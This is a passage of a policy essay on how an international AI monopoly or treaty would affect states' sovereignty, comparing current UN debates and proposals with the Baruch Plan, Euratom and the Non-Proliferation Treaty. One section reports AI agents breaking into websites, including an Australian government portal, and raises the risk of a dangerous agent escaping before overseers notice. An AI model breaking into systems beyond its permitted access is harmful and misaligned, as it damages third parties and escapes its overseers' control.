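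The United States also wants to protect its lead in AI, which, unlike self-government, only one country can have at a time. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the US back in its race with China. He also told the UN that his country was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report.

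American officials offer other countries their own definition of sovereignty. For Kratsios, a country has real AI sovereignty when it owns the best available technology and uses it to benefit its citizens. He thinks no country can realistically build the whole supply chain itself, so he advises governments to buy American chips and data centres, adapt American models to local languages, and keep their data at home. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made a similar argument in June 2026 for "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs.

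In Krasner's terms, a country that accepts this offer keeps its Westphalian sovereignty, because no foreign body licenses anything on its territory. It also has some control over how its citizens use AI. But it needs new chips and newer models every few years, and Washington decides what American companies may export. In his speech, for example, Kratsios praised Trump for repealing the previous administration's "diffusion framework", a set of limits on AI exports that he said placed India in a second tier of partners. India's government had no vote on either the framework or its repeal.

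### Objections from China, Russia and India

China wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance that the US refuses to give it. In the 2025 debate, its representative asked for rules based on "broad consensus" and welcomed both the new panel and the yearly dialogue. He objected to exclusion, attacking countries that cut supply chains and build high fences around a small yard, a reference to American export controls on advanced technology. A year later, China's ambassador Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their lead "through monopoly in their quest for digital hegemony", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports.

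According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. China gives up very little by taking this position at present, because a body that acts only by broad consensus could hardly refuse a Chinese company permission to train a model, and China has a veto in the Security Council. So its support for the UN doesn't show whether it would let American inspectors into its data centres, as MIRI's draft treaty requires.

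Russia's objection comes closer to the American one. Its representative told the Council in 2025 that Western states were overrepresented there and might impose rules that protected their technological lead. He predicted that the same small group of countries would decide which uses of AI were responsible. (The Soviet Union had similar worries in 1946 about an American plan for international control of atomic energy.) At the Council's meeting in September 2026, a Russian diplomat said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Kratsios had told the same meeting that each country should regulate for its own people.

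In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a resolution that Russia had drafted with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The resolution opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, asks for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

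The vote is weaker evidence of world opinion than the Russian coverage suggests, since 99 countries either voted against or abstained. Countries that voted against the resolution did not necessarily support a monopoly. CNews reports that Western governments mainly disliked the passages on sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop, but its source is a Russian diplomat. The resolution's supporters could use it against some AI monopolies more easily than others. A consortium open to every country might not count as the "small group of countries" the resolution refers to, but MacAskill's project, with nine founders and American control of 52% of the votes, probably would.

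India's concern is narrower. In the 2025 debate Sibi George, a senior Indian diplomat, said that "Access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted" (George (2025), in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). He also supported common standards for AI and wanted inclusive forums to handle arms control, so India did not object to international rules in general. It would have grounds to object to the clauses in MAGIC and MacAskill's plan that cut off chips or AI trade, unless it was sure of keeping its own access.

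### Governments that want more international control

Many governments would like stronger rules than the US will accept. Denmark supported a "cohesive global framework" in 2025. In September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). President Lula of Brazil also called for regulation. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had warned a year earlier that the gap between countries with and without AI could become a "silicon curtain".

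These statements don't commit anyone to a monopoly, or even to inspections. France supports a global mechanism but did not sign the September 2026 statement in favour of an oversight body modelled on the IAEA.

European governments have less reason to fear outside authority over AI in principle, because they have already accepted it. France told the Council in 2025 that it was implementing the European Union's regulation on high-risk uses of AI. That law is subject to the Union's voting rules and court, so France has already given up some Westphalian sovereignty over AI without a global treaty. However, the EU regulates AI products and doesn't stop a member from building its own frontier model.

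The US has been willing to talk to China directly. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the dialogue had begun. Each side would warn the other about serious incidents, and he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

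Neither government gave the other any right to decide or inspect anything, so neither lost authority. The dialogue fits Kratsios's principle that each nation should regulate for itself. It also fits the American aim of keeping its lead in AI, which a hotline and a comparison of testing methods don't threaten. Trump rejected global regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same November meeting in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

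### Two questions for sorting the objections

A government that would still object if it kept its full legal authority is worried at least partly about control. One that would still object if it had guaranteed access to the AI on the same terms as everyone else is worried at least partly about authority. The table applies both tests to the main objections.

| Objection | Raised by | Remains with full legal authority? | Remains with equal access? | Mainly about |
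| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders would replace national self-government | US | No | Yes | Authority |
| International bureaucracy would slow AI down | US | No | Yes | Authority |
| Centralised power over AI could serve tyranny | US | Yes | Yes | Both |
| The leading country would lose its lead | US | Yes | Yes | Control |
| A few Western states would decide which uses are responsible | Russia | No | Yes | Authority |
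| A few states and companies would monopolise AI | China, Russia | Yes | No | Control |
| Restrictions would keep the technology from developing countries | India, China | Yes | No | Control |

The tyranny objection holds up against both questions because whoever runs the only frontier AI can use it in ways other states can't stop. A member might keep every legal right it has today and still be unable to resist. Guaranteed access would help only as long as the body that runs the AI kept its promise.

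The second question is misleading about the American lead. The US would object to equal access because it would lose its lead, which has nothing to do with legal authority. A better test for a leading country is whether it would still object if it were sure to stay ahead. The US probably would not. MacAskill seems to have something like this in mind when he gives the US a majority of the votes and daily control of the project.

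Governments also choose their arguments to suit their audience. A country with a lead to protect has good reason to talk about self-determination, which appeals to everyone, while a country that is behind has good reason to talk about sharing. The table sorts only what governments have said so far. China, for example, might well raise objections about authority if it were offered equal access in return for inspections.

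Even so, designing a monopoly to meet one government's objection can strengthen another's. Guaranteed equal access would address India's objection and most of China's stated complaint, but it would strengthen the American objection. An American majority might reassure Washington, but Fu Cong could then call it the monopoly he had warned about.

### What a state without frontier developers has to lose

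The objections about control assume that states now have some control over AI that a monopoly would take away, which is doubtful for most of them. The most developed argument about their position is in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 researchers whose lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The memo estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025 the US had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and China had 231,000. The other six members of the G7 (the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Canada) had 79,000 combined, about a fourteenth of the US total.

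The gap has probably grown since then. The memo expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Kratsios said in New Delhi that the four largest alone planned to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026.

Abecassis and colleagues think this leaves most countries with a choice between dependency and weakness. If a country depends on American or Chinese AI, the supplier's government or companies could copy its data, raise prices, hold back the best models or cut off the service, and the supplier's values would come with the model. They worry especially about public services, because citizens can't switch tax offices the way a company can switch AI suppliers. A country that avoids foreign AI for these reasons risks weakness instead, as its economy and armed forces fall behind those of countries that use it. In the worst case, they suggest, it might be unable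 to take part in whole sectors of the economy at any price.

Many countries have already begun to depend on American AI. Kratsios boasted that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the US.

A government that buys American AI keeps its authority to ban, tax or regulate it, and nobody disputes that right. But it loses domestic sovereignty when its own offices can't run without a foreign service, and interdependence sovereignty when it can't keep that service out without great harm to itself. Sovereignty could pass to companies without any treaty. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-author of the memo, told the Security Council in 2025 that people must not "cede our collective human and national sovereignty to companies".

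The memo is more convincing about what a supplier could do than about how likely the supplier is to do it. Countries also depend on foreign aircraft, medicines and software, and usually don't think they have lost their sovereignty as a result. Models with openly published weights offer another way to reduce dependence, because a government can run one on its own machines and nobody can take back a copy it has already downloaded. How good this option is depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The memo is inconsistent about this lag, putting it at three months for certain capabilities in one passage and at more than six months in another. With a three-month lag, a country could avoid most of the dependency with a modest sacrifice.

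Abecassis and colleagues reply that some open models have licences that forbid military use, and that as models become more dangerous, security agencies will press companies to stop publishing weights. The licences seem a minor obstacle for a government in an emergency. The second point is stronger, because countries that rely on open models need a foreign company to keep releasing them.

### The break-in at an Australian government portal

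A government can also lose control to AI that it never chose to use. Hürriyet Daily News reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Other AI companies then reported similar incidents.

Australia had signed no AI treaty and kept all its authority. Its law already made it a crime to break into a government computer, and no other state claimed a right to enter this one. The agents got in anyway. Australian officials can investigate, but much of the evidence about why the agents did this is probably on an American company's servers. Weakness, in the memo's sense, usually means falling behind over years, whereas here a foreign company's software got past a government's defences even though the American state had not decided to attack.

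Foreign spies have broken into government computers for decades, and few people would conclude that the victims had stopped being sovereign. One break-in doesn't prove that Australia has lost control of its networks in general, but it gives Australia a concrete reason to want some influence over the company, which it lacks under existing arrangements.

Under MacAskill's project, Australia would be a founder and could block a release if three other founders agreed. In exchange, it would need permission for training runs that no Australian company is close to attempting. This looks like a good bargain for Australia, but its value depends on whether the founders would notice a dangerous agent before it escaped. A monopoly's own agents could break into a portal just as OpenAI's did.

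### Pooling resources without a monopoly

Abecassis and colleagues instead propose that countries with researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to reach the frontier alone, build frontier AI together. The memo calls these countries "bridge powers" and compares their partnership with three other ways of getting frontier AI. The last column of this table adds what each would still leave a country relying on.

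| Route | How close to the frontier, according to the memo | What the country still relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy access to closed models | Several months behind | The supplier's willingness to keep serving it |
| Use open models | More than six months behind | Foreign companies continuing to publish weights |
| Fund a national company | Behind, with fragmented efforts | Large subsidies, perhaps foreign owners, and imported chips |
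| Join a multinational partnership | Competitive, if the members pool enough | Its partners, and imported chips |

The partnership would not forbid anyone, member or not, to train AI. Members would still decide matters on their own territory, and inspectors would have no right to enter their data centres. Members would give up some say over the joint project, because under the memo's proposal the project's managers could act without waiting for every government to agree. This is a small loss of authority, confined to a project each member has chosen to fund. According to the memo, the partnership would reinforce its members' sovereignty. In Krasner's terms, they would gain control that none of them could have alone.

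It is less clear whether they could reach the frontier. The memo cites a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, five planned European sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, and over €20 billion in EU commitments. It also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That figure includes people who left long ago, and those with well-paid jobs in California may not want to return.

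Money is a more serious problem. The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. According to a note in the memo, the head of Anthropic, a leading American developer, expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. If he was right, costs would reach that level about two years sooner than the plan assumes. Either way, the EU's €20 billion would be a small fraction of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

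Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership need not match American spending. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. They want the partnership to pursue new methods and reliability, which companies and governments with sensitive work may value more than raw ability. They also argue that a failed attempt would leave behind trained people, good data and useful infrastructure. These are fair reasons to invest, but a partnership that ended up some distance behind the frontier would leave its members with much of the dependency they joined to escape.

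The memo concedes in its notes that all four routes need computing power, and adds, "In practice, this means U.S.-produced GPUs", the processors used to train AI. The partnership would therefore replace dependence on American models with dependence on American hardware. That is still an improvement, because a company can switch off an online service immediately, whereas chips already installed in a German data centre would keep working after an export ban. But chips go out of date within a few years, and the US could slow the project by refusing to sell the next generation.

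An AI monopoly would close off this route. The partnership would have to train at the frontier to achieve its purpose, and the thresholds in the proposed treaties are meant to cover such training. Under MacAskill's plan the partners would need the project's approval, which the US could refuse by itself. Under MAGIC they couldn't train at the frontier at all. A right to train frontier AI that is useless to Spain or Canada alone may be valuable to ten such countries together, and each would give up its share of that possibility by joining a monopoly.

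MacAskill's choice of founders would also make the partnership harder to form. Founders such as Germany, Japan and Canada would have votes in the American-led project, so they would have less reason to build a rival. France, India and other countries outside the founding group would have to find the money and researchers without those founders.

### Which states would lose authority, and which would lose control

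A monopoly's effect on a state depends mainly on whether the state could build frontier AI today and whether it would be part of the project.

| State | Authority | Control | Main loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US, in a project where others can block it | Loses the sole right to decide on release | Loses some of its lead | Both |
| China, as a member | Accepts licences or inspectors | Loses its independent programme, gains sight of others' | Both |
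| China, outside the project | Keeps it | Loses access to chips and AI trade | Control |
| Countries with AI resources but no frontier developer, as founders | Lose the right to build, alone or together | Gain votes over AI they don't build | Authority |
| Countries without an AI industry, as later members | Lose a right they can't now use | Gain if access is guaranteed | Little |
| Countries without an AI industry, cut off from trade | Keep it | Lose the AI services they import | Control |

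The US and China have the most to lose because they are the only countries with both the right to build frontier AI and plenty of computing power to do it. How much the US would lose depends heavily on the plan. It would keep control of most decisions under MacAskill's plan, but under MIRI's, the US and China would both have to stop frontier training and admit each other's inspectors.

Countries like Germany or South Korea would gain a vote they lack today, but the main thing they would lose is the option of a joint project. A government should be reluctant to make this trade if it thinks the project would reach the frontier, and much more willing if it expects the project to run out of money.

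The entry "little" for countries without an AI industry assumes a high threshold and describes the position in 2026. MIRI's much lower limits would affect even a country whose only large computer belongs to a university. Chips and training methods also improve, so a small country may in ten years be able to afford a training run that only a giant company can afford now. A treaty with a fixed threshold would by then forbid something that country could do, and its government would need a way to raise the threshold or leave.

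## Common ownership of nuclear material: the Baruch Plan and Euratom

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, but the Soviet Union refused. Eleven years later six Western European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, and agreed that it would own their enriched uranium and plutonium. Both schemes called for common ownership of a dangerous technology, as an AI monopoly would, but they gave the owner very different powers over its property.

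### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did the most to shape their findings, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The State Department published the findings in March 1946 as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

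The report divided atomic work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. Countries could continue safe work, such as making radioactive tracers. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own and control everything dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

The division was meant to make inspection easier. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector who found one in a national programme would have to guess what the government intended. If only the Authority could run such plants, one in anyone else's hands would be a violation whatever the government intended. The same reasoning supports a sole developer for frontier AI, because it is easier to notice a forbidden training run than to judge whether a company is conducting a permitted one safely.

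According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the report relied on cooperation in peaceful technology, with the international body as sole owner, and did not propose to outlaw nuclear weapons. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch changed it.

Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, added a ban on bombs and a list of international crimes. The crimes included possessing a bomb, separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's plants and running dangerous projects without its licence. He suggested that courts might try individuals for them, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He was less definite about ownership. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities,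 and uranium and thorium deposits would come under its "dominion", on terms that depended on local geology and economics.

The Authority would still have had extensive powers inside member states. It would have run every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and owned the material. It would have had the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. It would have licensed other atomic activities, including research reactors, and had the right to inspect them. National atomic agencies would have been subordinate to it wherever its work required.

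Baruch wanted the dangerous plants spread around the world, so a member might have had a factory on its own soil under foreign managers. By Krasner's test, that is a larger loss of Westphalian sovereignty than a visit from an inspector. Baruch expected objections about sovereignty, and told the commission that ordinary people were unwilling to be "fobbed off by mouthings about narrow sovereignty". MacAskill's project, which would have an American majority, could do something similar to Japan or Germany, which might host its data centres.

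He also thought the Authority had to lead the world in atomic research. He argued that only the best-informed agency could tell dangerous work from harmless work, and that the line between them would move as the science advanced. Miotti's AI agency would do its own research for much the same reason.

### The veto and the order of concessions

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members vetoes them. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. His reason was that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The exception would have applied to the US too, but in 1946 the US could usually count on a majority in the Council and the Soviet Union could not.

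Baruch proposed introducing international control in stages, with the American concessions coming late. During the negotiations, the US would disclose only what others needed to understand its proposals. It would release more once states had ratified the treaty, and would give up control of its own programme as each stage required. It would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over all its knowledge of atomic energy production only after an adequate control system, with punishments for violations, was working.

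One reason for this caution, according to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, is that part of the American monopoly was knowledge, and sharing any of it could speed up a rival's bomb programme. Although a government can stop a uranium shipment in transit, it also can't take back knowledge it has already shared.

Baruch gave no dates for the stages, and he made the whole American commitment subject to US constitutional processes, which would have let the Senate refuse it. Another member state might therefore have let in the Authority's surveyors and managers while the US still had its bombs and was making more.

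### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a short draft treaty, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned making or using atomic weapons. States would also have had to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, according to a US government chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. Only the US had any stocks. A separate proposal covered the control of peaceful uses.

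Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit outside managers before the US gave up its bombs. Gromyko's proposal would have required the US to give up its bombs before there was a system for checking whether other countries were making them.

Some Soviet objections concerned lasting American advantage. In February 1947, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided and said they came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country. He complained that the US was using continued bomb production as a "lever for political pressure" until others accepted its terms. He also thought the monopoly could not last. The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* records his June 1946 prediction that the secret would inevitably become the property of many countries. But a temporary monopoly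 could still do a lot of damage to countries that lacked the bomb in the meantime.

Other objections concerned outside authority. Gromyko held to the principle that each sovereign nation would punish violators within its own borders, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from July 1946. At the end of that month he said he had been misinterpreted as favouring only national punishment. He said the Security Council could impose sanctions, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (reported in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*). In his 1947 speech he criticised the Authority's right to possess and manage atomic plants, and in a later speech that year he argued that such ownership would let outsiders interfere in a country's economic life. Such interference would have affected a central part of the Soviet system, in which the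 state planned the economy and owned the factories.

Gromyko's defence of the veto was partly a defence of Soviet authority, because the veto kept other states from authorising action against the Soviet Union. But the veto was also a privilege of five countries, so it did not protect the sovereignty of Mexico or Egypt. Gromyko was more flexible about everyday control. He accepted that an inspection body could take some decisions by majority under its own rules, which would have been a modest form of pooling, provided that punishment stayed with the Security Council.

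The Soviet objection to outside authority outlasted most of the American advantage, a rough sign that it was the deeper of the two objections. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. In January 1952 its delegation proposed that the ban and strict international control take effect at the same time, dropping its demand that the ban come first. It still insisted that the control body have no right to interfere in states' domestic affairs, according to the ICAAD chronology.

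That is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moscow risked nothing by making an offer that the other side was likely to refuse. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet bomb programme was already under way, and if Stalin had decided to have a bomb regardless, no redesign of the Authority would have persuaded him to accept the plan.

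On 30 December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none for the essentials of the American plan. The Soviet Union abstained, as did Poland, whose government Moscow dominated. The vote had little effect, because the commission could only report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. By June 1948 a majority of the commission supported an American proposal to suspend its work. The Ukrainian delegate attacked the proposal in the Security Council as a plan to wreck the Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons.

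Most of the ten governments that voted yes had no atomic industry, so, like countries without AI developers today, they had little to lose.

### What Euratom owns

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957. In the original text, on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu, one of the Community's tasks is to exercise a right of ownership over "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The articles implementing this remain in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

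Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty makes special fissile materials the property of the Community, whoever produces or imports them. Article 87 gives member states and companies the "unlimited right of use and consumption" of any such material that has properly come into their possession, subject to the treaty's rules on safety, supply and inspection. Article 91 leaves ownership of everything else, including reactors, to national law.

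The accounting rules show that the title is worth little. Suppose a power company imports enriched uranium worth €10 million. Ownership passes to the Community, so the Community's account is debited €10 million and the company's is credited. But the Community leaves the uranium with the company, so a second entry reverses the first and no money changes hands. The company keeps any later gain in the uranium's value and bears any loss.

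An ordinary owner can use a thing, profit from it and keep others away from it, but Euratom can do very little of this with the fissile material it owns. It may require a company to deposit surplus material in a supervised store, but it must return the material as soon as the company asks. The European Union still lists the article that created the account as in force.

### Supply and inspection

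Euratom's Supply Agency looks more powerful on paper. It has an exclusive right to make contracts for ores and nuclear fuel from inside or outside the Community, and producers must offer it their output first. In return, it must treat users equally. It must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it, and in a shortage it generally divides the supply in proportion to orders.

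The exceptions are generous. Producers keep possession of the fissile material they make and can use it for their own needs. Small quantities for research can be exempt, and many contracts for processing fuel are too. If the Agency can't deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at an excessive price, users can buy directly from abroad for a year at a time unless the Commission, the Community's executive, objects. In practice, users usually negotiate their own contracts and the Agency then signs them, so companies control most of the business even though the Agency has the authority to conclude the contracts.

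The members did give up a good deal of control over inspection. The Commission recruits the inspectors and consults a government only before an inspector's first visit to its territory. After that, inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to check on nuclear material. If someone refuses access, the President of the Court of Justice decides within three days whether to compel the inspection. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. Once an order is issued, the national authorities must get the inspectors in.

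The Commission can also punish companies without their government's permission. It can issue a warning, take away a company's nuclear material, or put the company under outside administration for up to four months, though it must agree with the government on the administrator. A company can appeal to the court, and an appeal normally suspends the penalty. Six states thus accepted outside inspection and punishment without a national veto, which were among the things Gromyko had opposed most strongly.

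Euratom's members gave up some international legal sovereignty too. A member that wants a nuclear agreement with an outside country must show the Commission the draft. If the Commission objects that the draft conflicts with Euratom's rules, the member can't conclude the agreement until it has met the objection or the court has ruled on the question.

| | Baruch Plan | Euratom |
| --- | --- | --- |
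| Who owns the dangerous material | The Authority | The Community, in name |
| Who runs the plants | The Authority | National companies and governments |
| Who decides how to use the material | The Authority, through leases and licences | Whoever lawfully holds it |
| Inspection | Everywhere the Authority's work required | Civil material, with court orders if anyone refuses |
| Punishment | UN sanctions without a veto | Commission sanctions on companies, with an appeal |
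| Nuclear weapons | Forbidden to every state | Left to each state |

### What France kept

France was moving towards a bomb while it negotiated the Euratom treaty, and in 1956 its government assured parliament that Euratom would not prevent one. France tested its first weapon in February 1960, a little over two years after the treaty took effect.

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty exempts material from inspection once a state is specially processing it for defence, or has placed it in a military establishment under an operational plan. Article 86 gives the Community ownership only of material that is subject to inspection, so exempt material, such as the plutonium in a French warhead, does not belong to Euratom. Even for civil material, inspectors check only that users are doing what they declared they would do, and the treaty forbids discrimination between uses. The treaty did not require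 members to forgo nuclear weapons, and most made that commitment later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

France also resisted the supply rules. The treaty allowed the Council, where member governments vote, to confirm these rules after seven years, and provided for new ones if it didn't. The Council neither confirmed nor replaced them. France argued that they had lapsed and for years made contracts without the Agency. In 1971 the Court of Justice ruled against France, finding that the old rules stayed in force until the Council adopted new ones. France could still veto future changes to the ownership and supply rules, because these require unanimity.

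### Britain's departure

Members can withdraw from Euratom under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which the Euratom treaty incorporates in place of an exit clause of its own. Britain, which joined in 1973, left Euratom and the European Union on 31 January 2020, although the rules still applied there until the end of that year.

Under the withdrawal agreement, fissile material in Britain stopped being Community property and passed to whoever already had the right to use it. A British power company, for example, became the legal owner of fuel it had already been free to burn. The changes in authority mattered more. A British regulator took over inspections from the Commission, and Britain made its own nuclear agreements with suppliers such as the US and Canada and new arrangements with the IAEA. It regained the right to negotiate these without the Commission's approval, but it also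 had to do the work that Euratom had done on its behalf. Euratom's system had never covered Britain's nuclear weapons.

Common ownership is easier to leave when each member keeps its share of the property at home. Britain could leave Euratom fairly easily because the reactors, the fuel and the engineers were already in Britain. A country that left MAGIC would be much worse off. It would recover the legal right to train frontier AI, but the models and the researchers would be in a secure facility, probably in another country.

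### Why Euratom passed, and what that means for AI

The simplest explanation for why Euratom was adopted and the Baruch Plan was not is that Euratom required governments to give up much less. They could accept common ownership because it hardly affected who ran the plants or used the fuel, and the treaty promised them a nuclear industry in return. Baruch's Authority would have managed the plants itself. A treaty modelled on Euratom could declare model weights the common property of all members while American companies went on running them in American data centres. It would be easy to sign but would give the other members little protection. In MacAskill's project, too, the shares matter less than who can decrypt the weights and shut down the machines.

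Which states took part also mattered. Ten of the commission's twelve members agreed in 1946, so the number of countries was not the main obstacle. Those ten could have made a treaty among themselves, but it would not have bound the Soviet Union, the country whose future bomb most worried them. Euratom's six members were all in NATO and had already put their coal and steel under a common authority, and they did not need Soviet consent for what they wanted to do.

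The nine founders in MacAskill's proposal look much more like Euratom's six than like the 1946 commission, which is a reason to think they could agree. But Euratom mainly existed to build up an industry, which could succeed whatever Moscow did, while a project to prevent a dangerous AI race fails if China keeps racing outside it. MIRI's draft treaty includes China from the beginning, so it faces Baruch's problem of reaching agreement with a rival power. Gromyko might have liked its unanimity rule, but Baruch would have objected that it gave the council no clear way to punish the United States or China.

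Euratom's military exemption is probably the part of the treaty that would transfer worst to AI. Without it France would very likely have refused to sign, given what its government had told parliament. The exemption was workable because a state can physically set aside some plutonium for warheads and leave the rest in civil reactors under inspection. A frontier model can't be divided this way, because the same model might both write software and plan a cyberattack. A government that could exempt "defence" training could therefore exempt any run it liked, which is a good reason for Miotti's ban to cover military AI. An AI treaty could still borrow from Article 87 by letting each member use the finished models for its own defence, with only their training under common control. This would give armed forces less than France got, since France could make its own weapons material.

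Baruch's plan would have required other countries to give up authority before the US gave up its advantage. Euratom largely avoided this problem because no member had a bomb to surrender in 1957, and the same obligations began for everyone on the same day. The situation with AI looks more like that of 1946, because the US has most of the world's computing power and would be negotiating while its companies trained new models. Other governments could describe every new release as a means of pressure, as Gromyko described the bombs.

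MIRI's proposal handles the question of which state gives up its lead first better than Baruch's plan did, because it stops frontier training in both the US and China. MacAskill would give the other founders votes and kill switches, but these are useful only if they arrive before the US has a decisive lead. Verification is also harder than it was for Baruch. Inspectors can count bombs and watch workers take them apart, but a developer that promises to delete its model weights can keep a copy on a few hard drives. If the leading state gives up its models last, the others have to trust that it kept no copy, and they may never be able to check.

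## Giving up nuclear weapons and accepting inspection

The diplomats who negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s dropped Baruch's idea of international ownership. Under the treaty, which took effect in 1970, members run their own reactors and fuel plants. Five may have nuclear weapons, and the others promise not to acquire any and let IAEA inspectors check their civil programmes. By the usual count the treaty has 191 parties, including North Korea, whose withdrawal the other members have never formally accepted. No other treaty has led so many states to renounce a weapon that a few others kept.

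The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the US, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967. France and China did not join until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

### What each article takes from a state

| Article | What it provides | Sovereignty it touches |
| --- | --- | --- |
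| II | States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them | None by Krasner's test, though a state may lose control of its defence |
| III | The same states accept IAEA checks on all their peaceful nuclear material | Westphalian |
| IV | All parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy | Protects domestic authority |
| VI | All parties promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament | None, since nobody can enforce it |
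| X | Any party may leave with three months' notice | Protects international legal sovereignty |

Article II is a promise about policy, which each government carries out itself. Keeping that promise can still reduce a state's control, because a neighbour with nuclear weapons can make threats that the state cannot answer.

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also bars exporters from selling nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can check the material. A country that stays out of the treaty therefore has trouble buying a reactor.

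Countries that wanted nuclear power got Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. It recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and entitles them to take part in exchanges of equipment and knowledge. The text does not settle whether this right includes enriching uranium, which can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. Iran and the US have argued about that for more than twenty years.

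Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers' side of the bargain, commits them to negotiate disarmament but sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts through treaties with each other, the last of which expired in February 2026.

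A state can withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain these events to the other parties and to the Security Council, but it does not need their agreement. The exit terms in MIRI's draft AI treaty are much stricter.

### What inspectors may do

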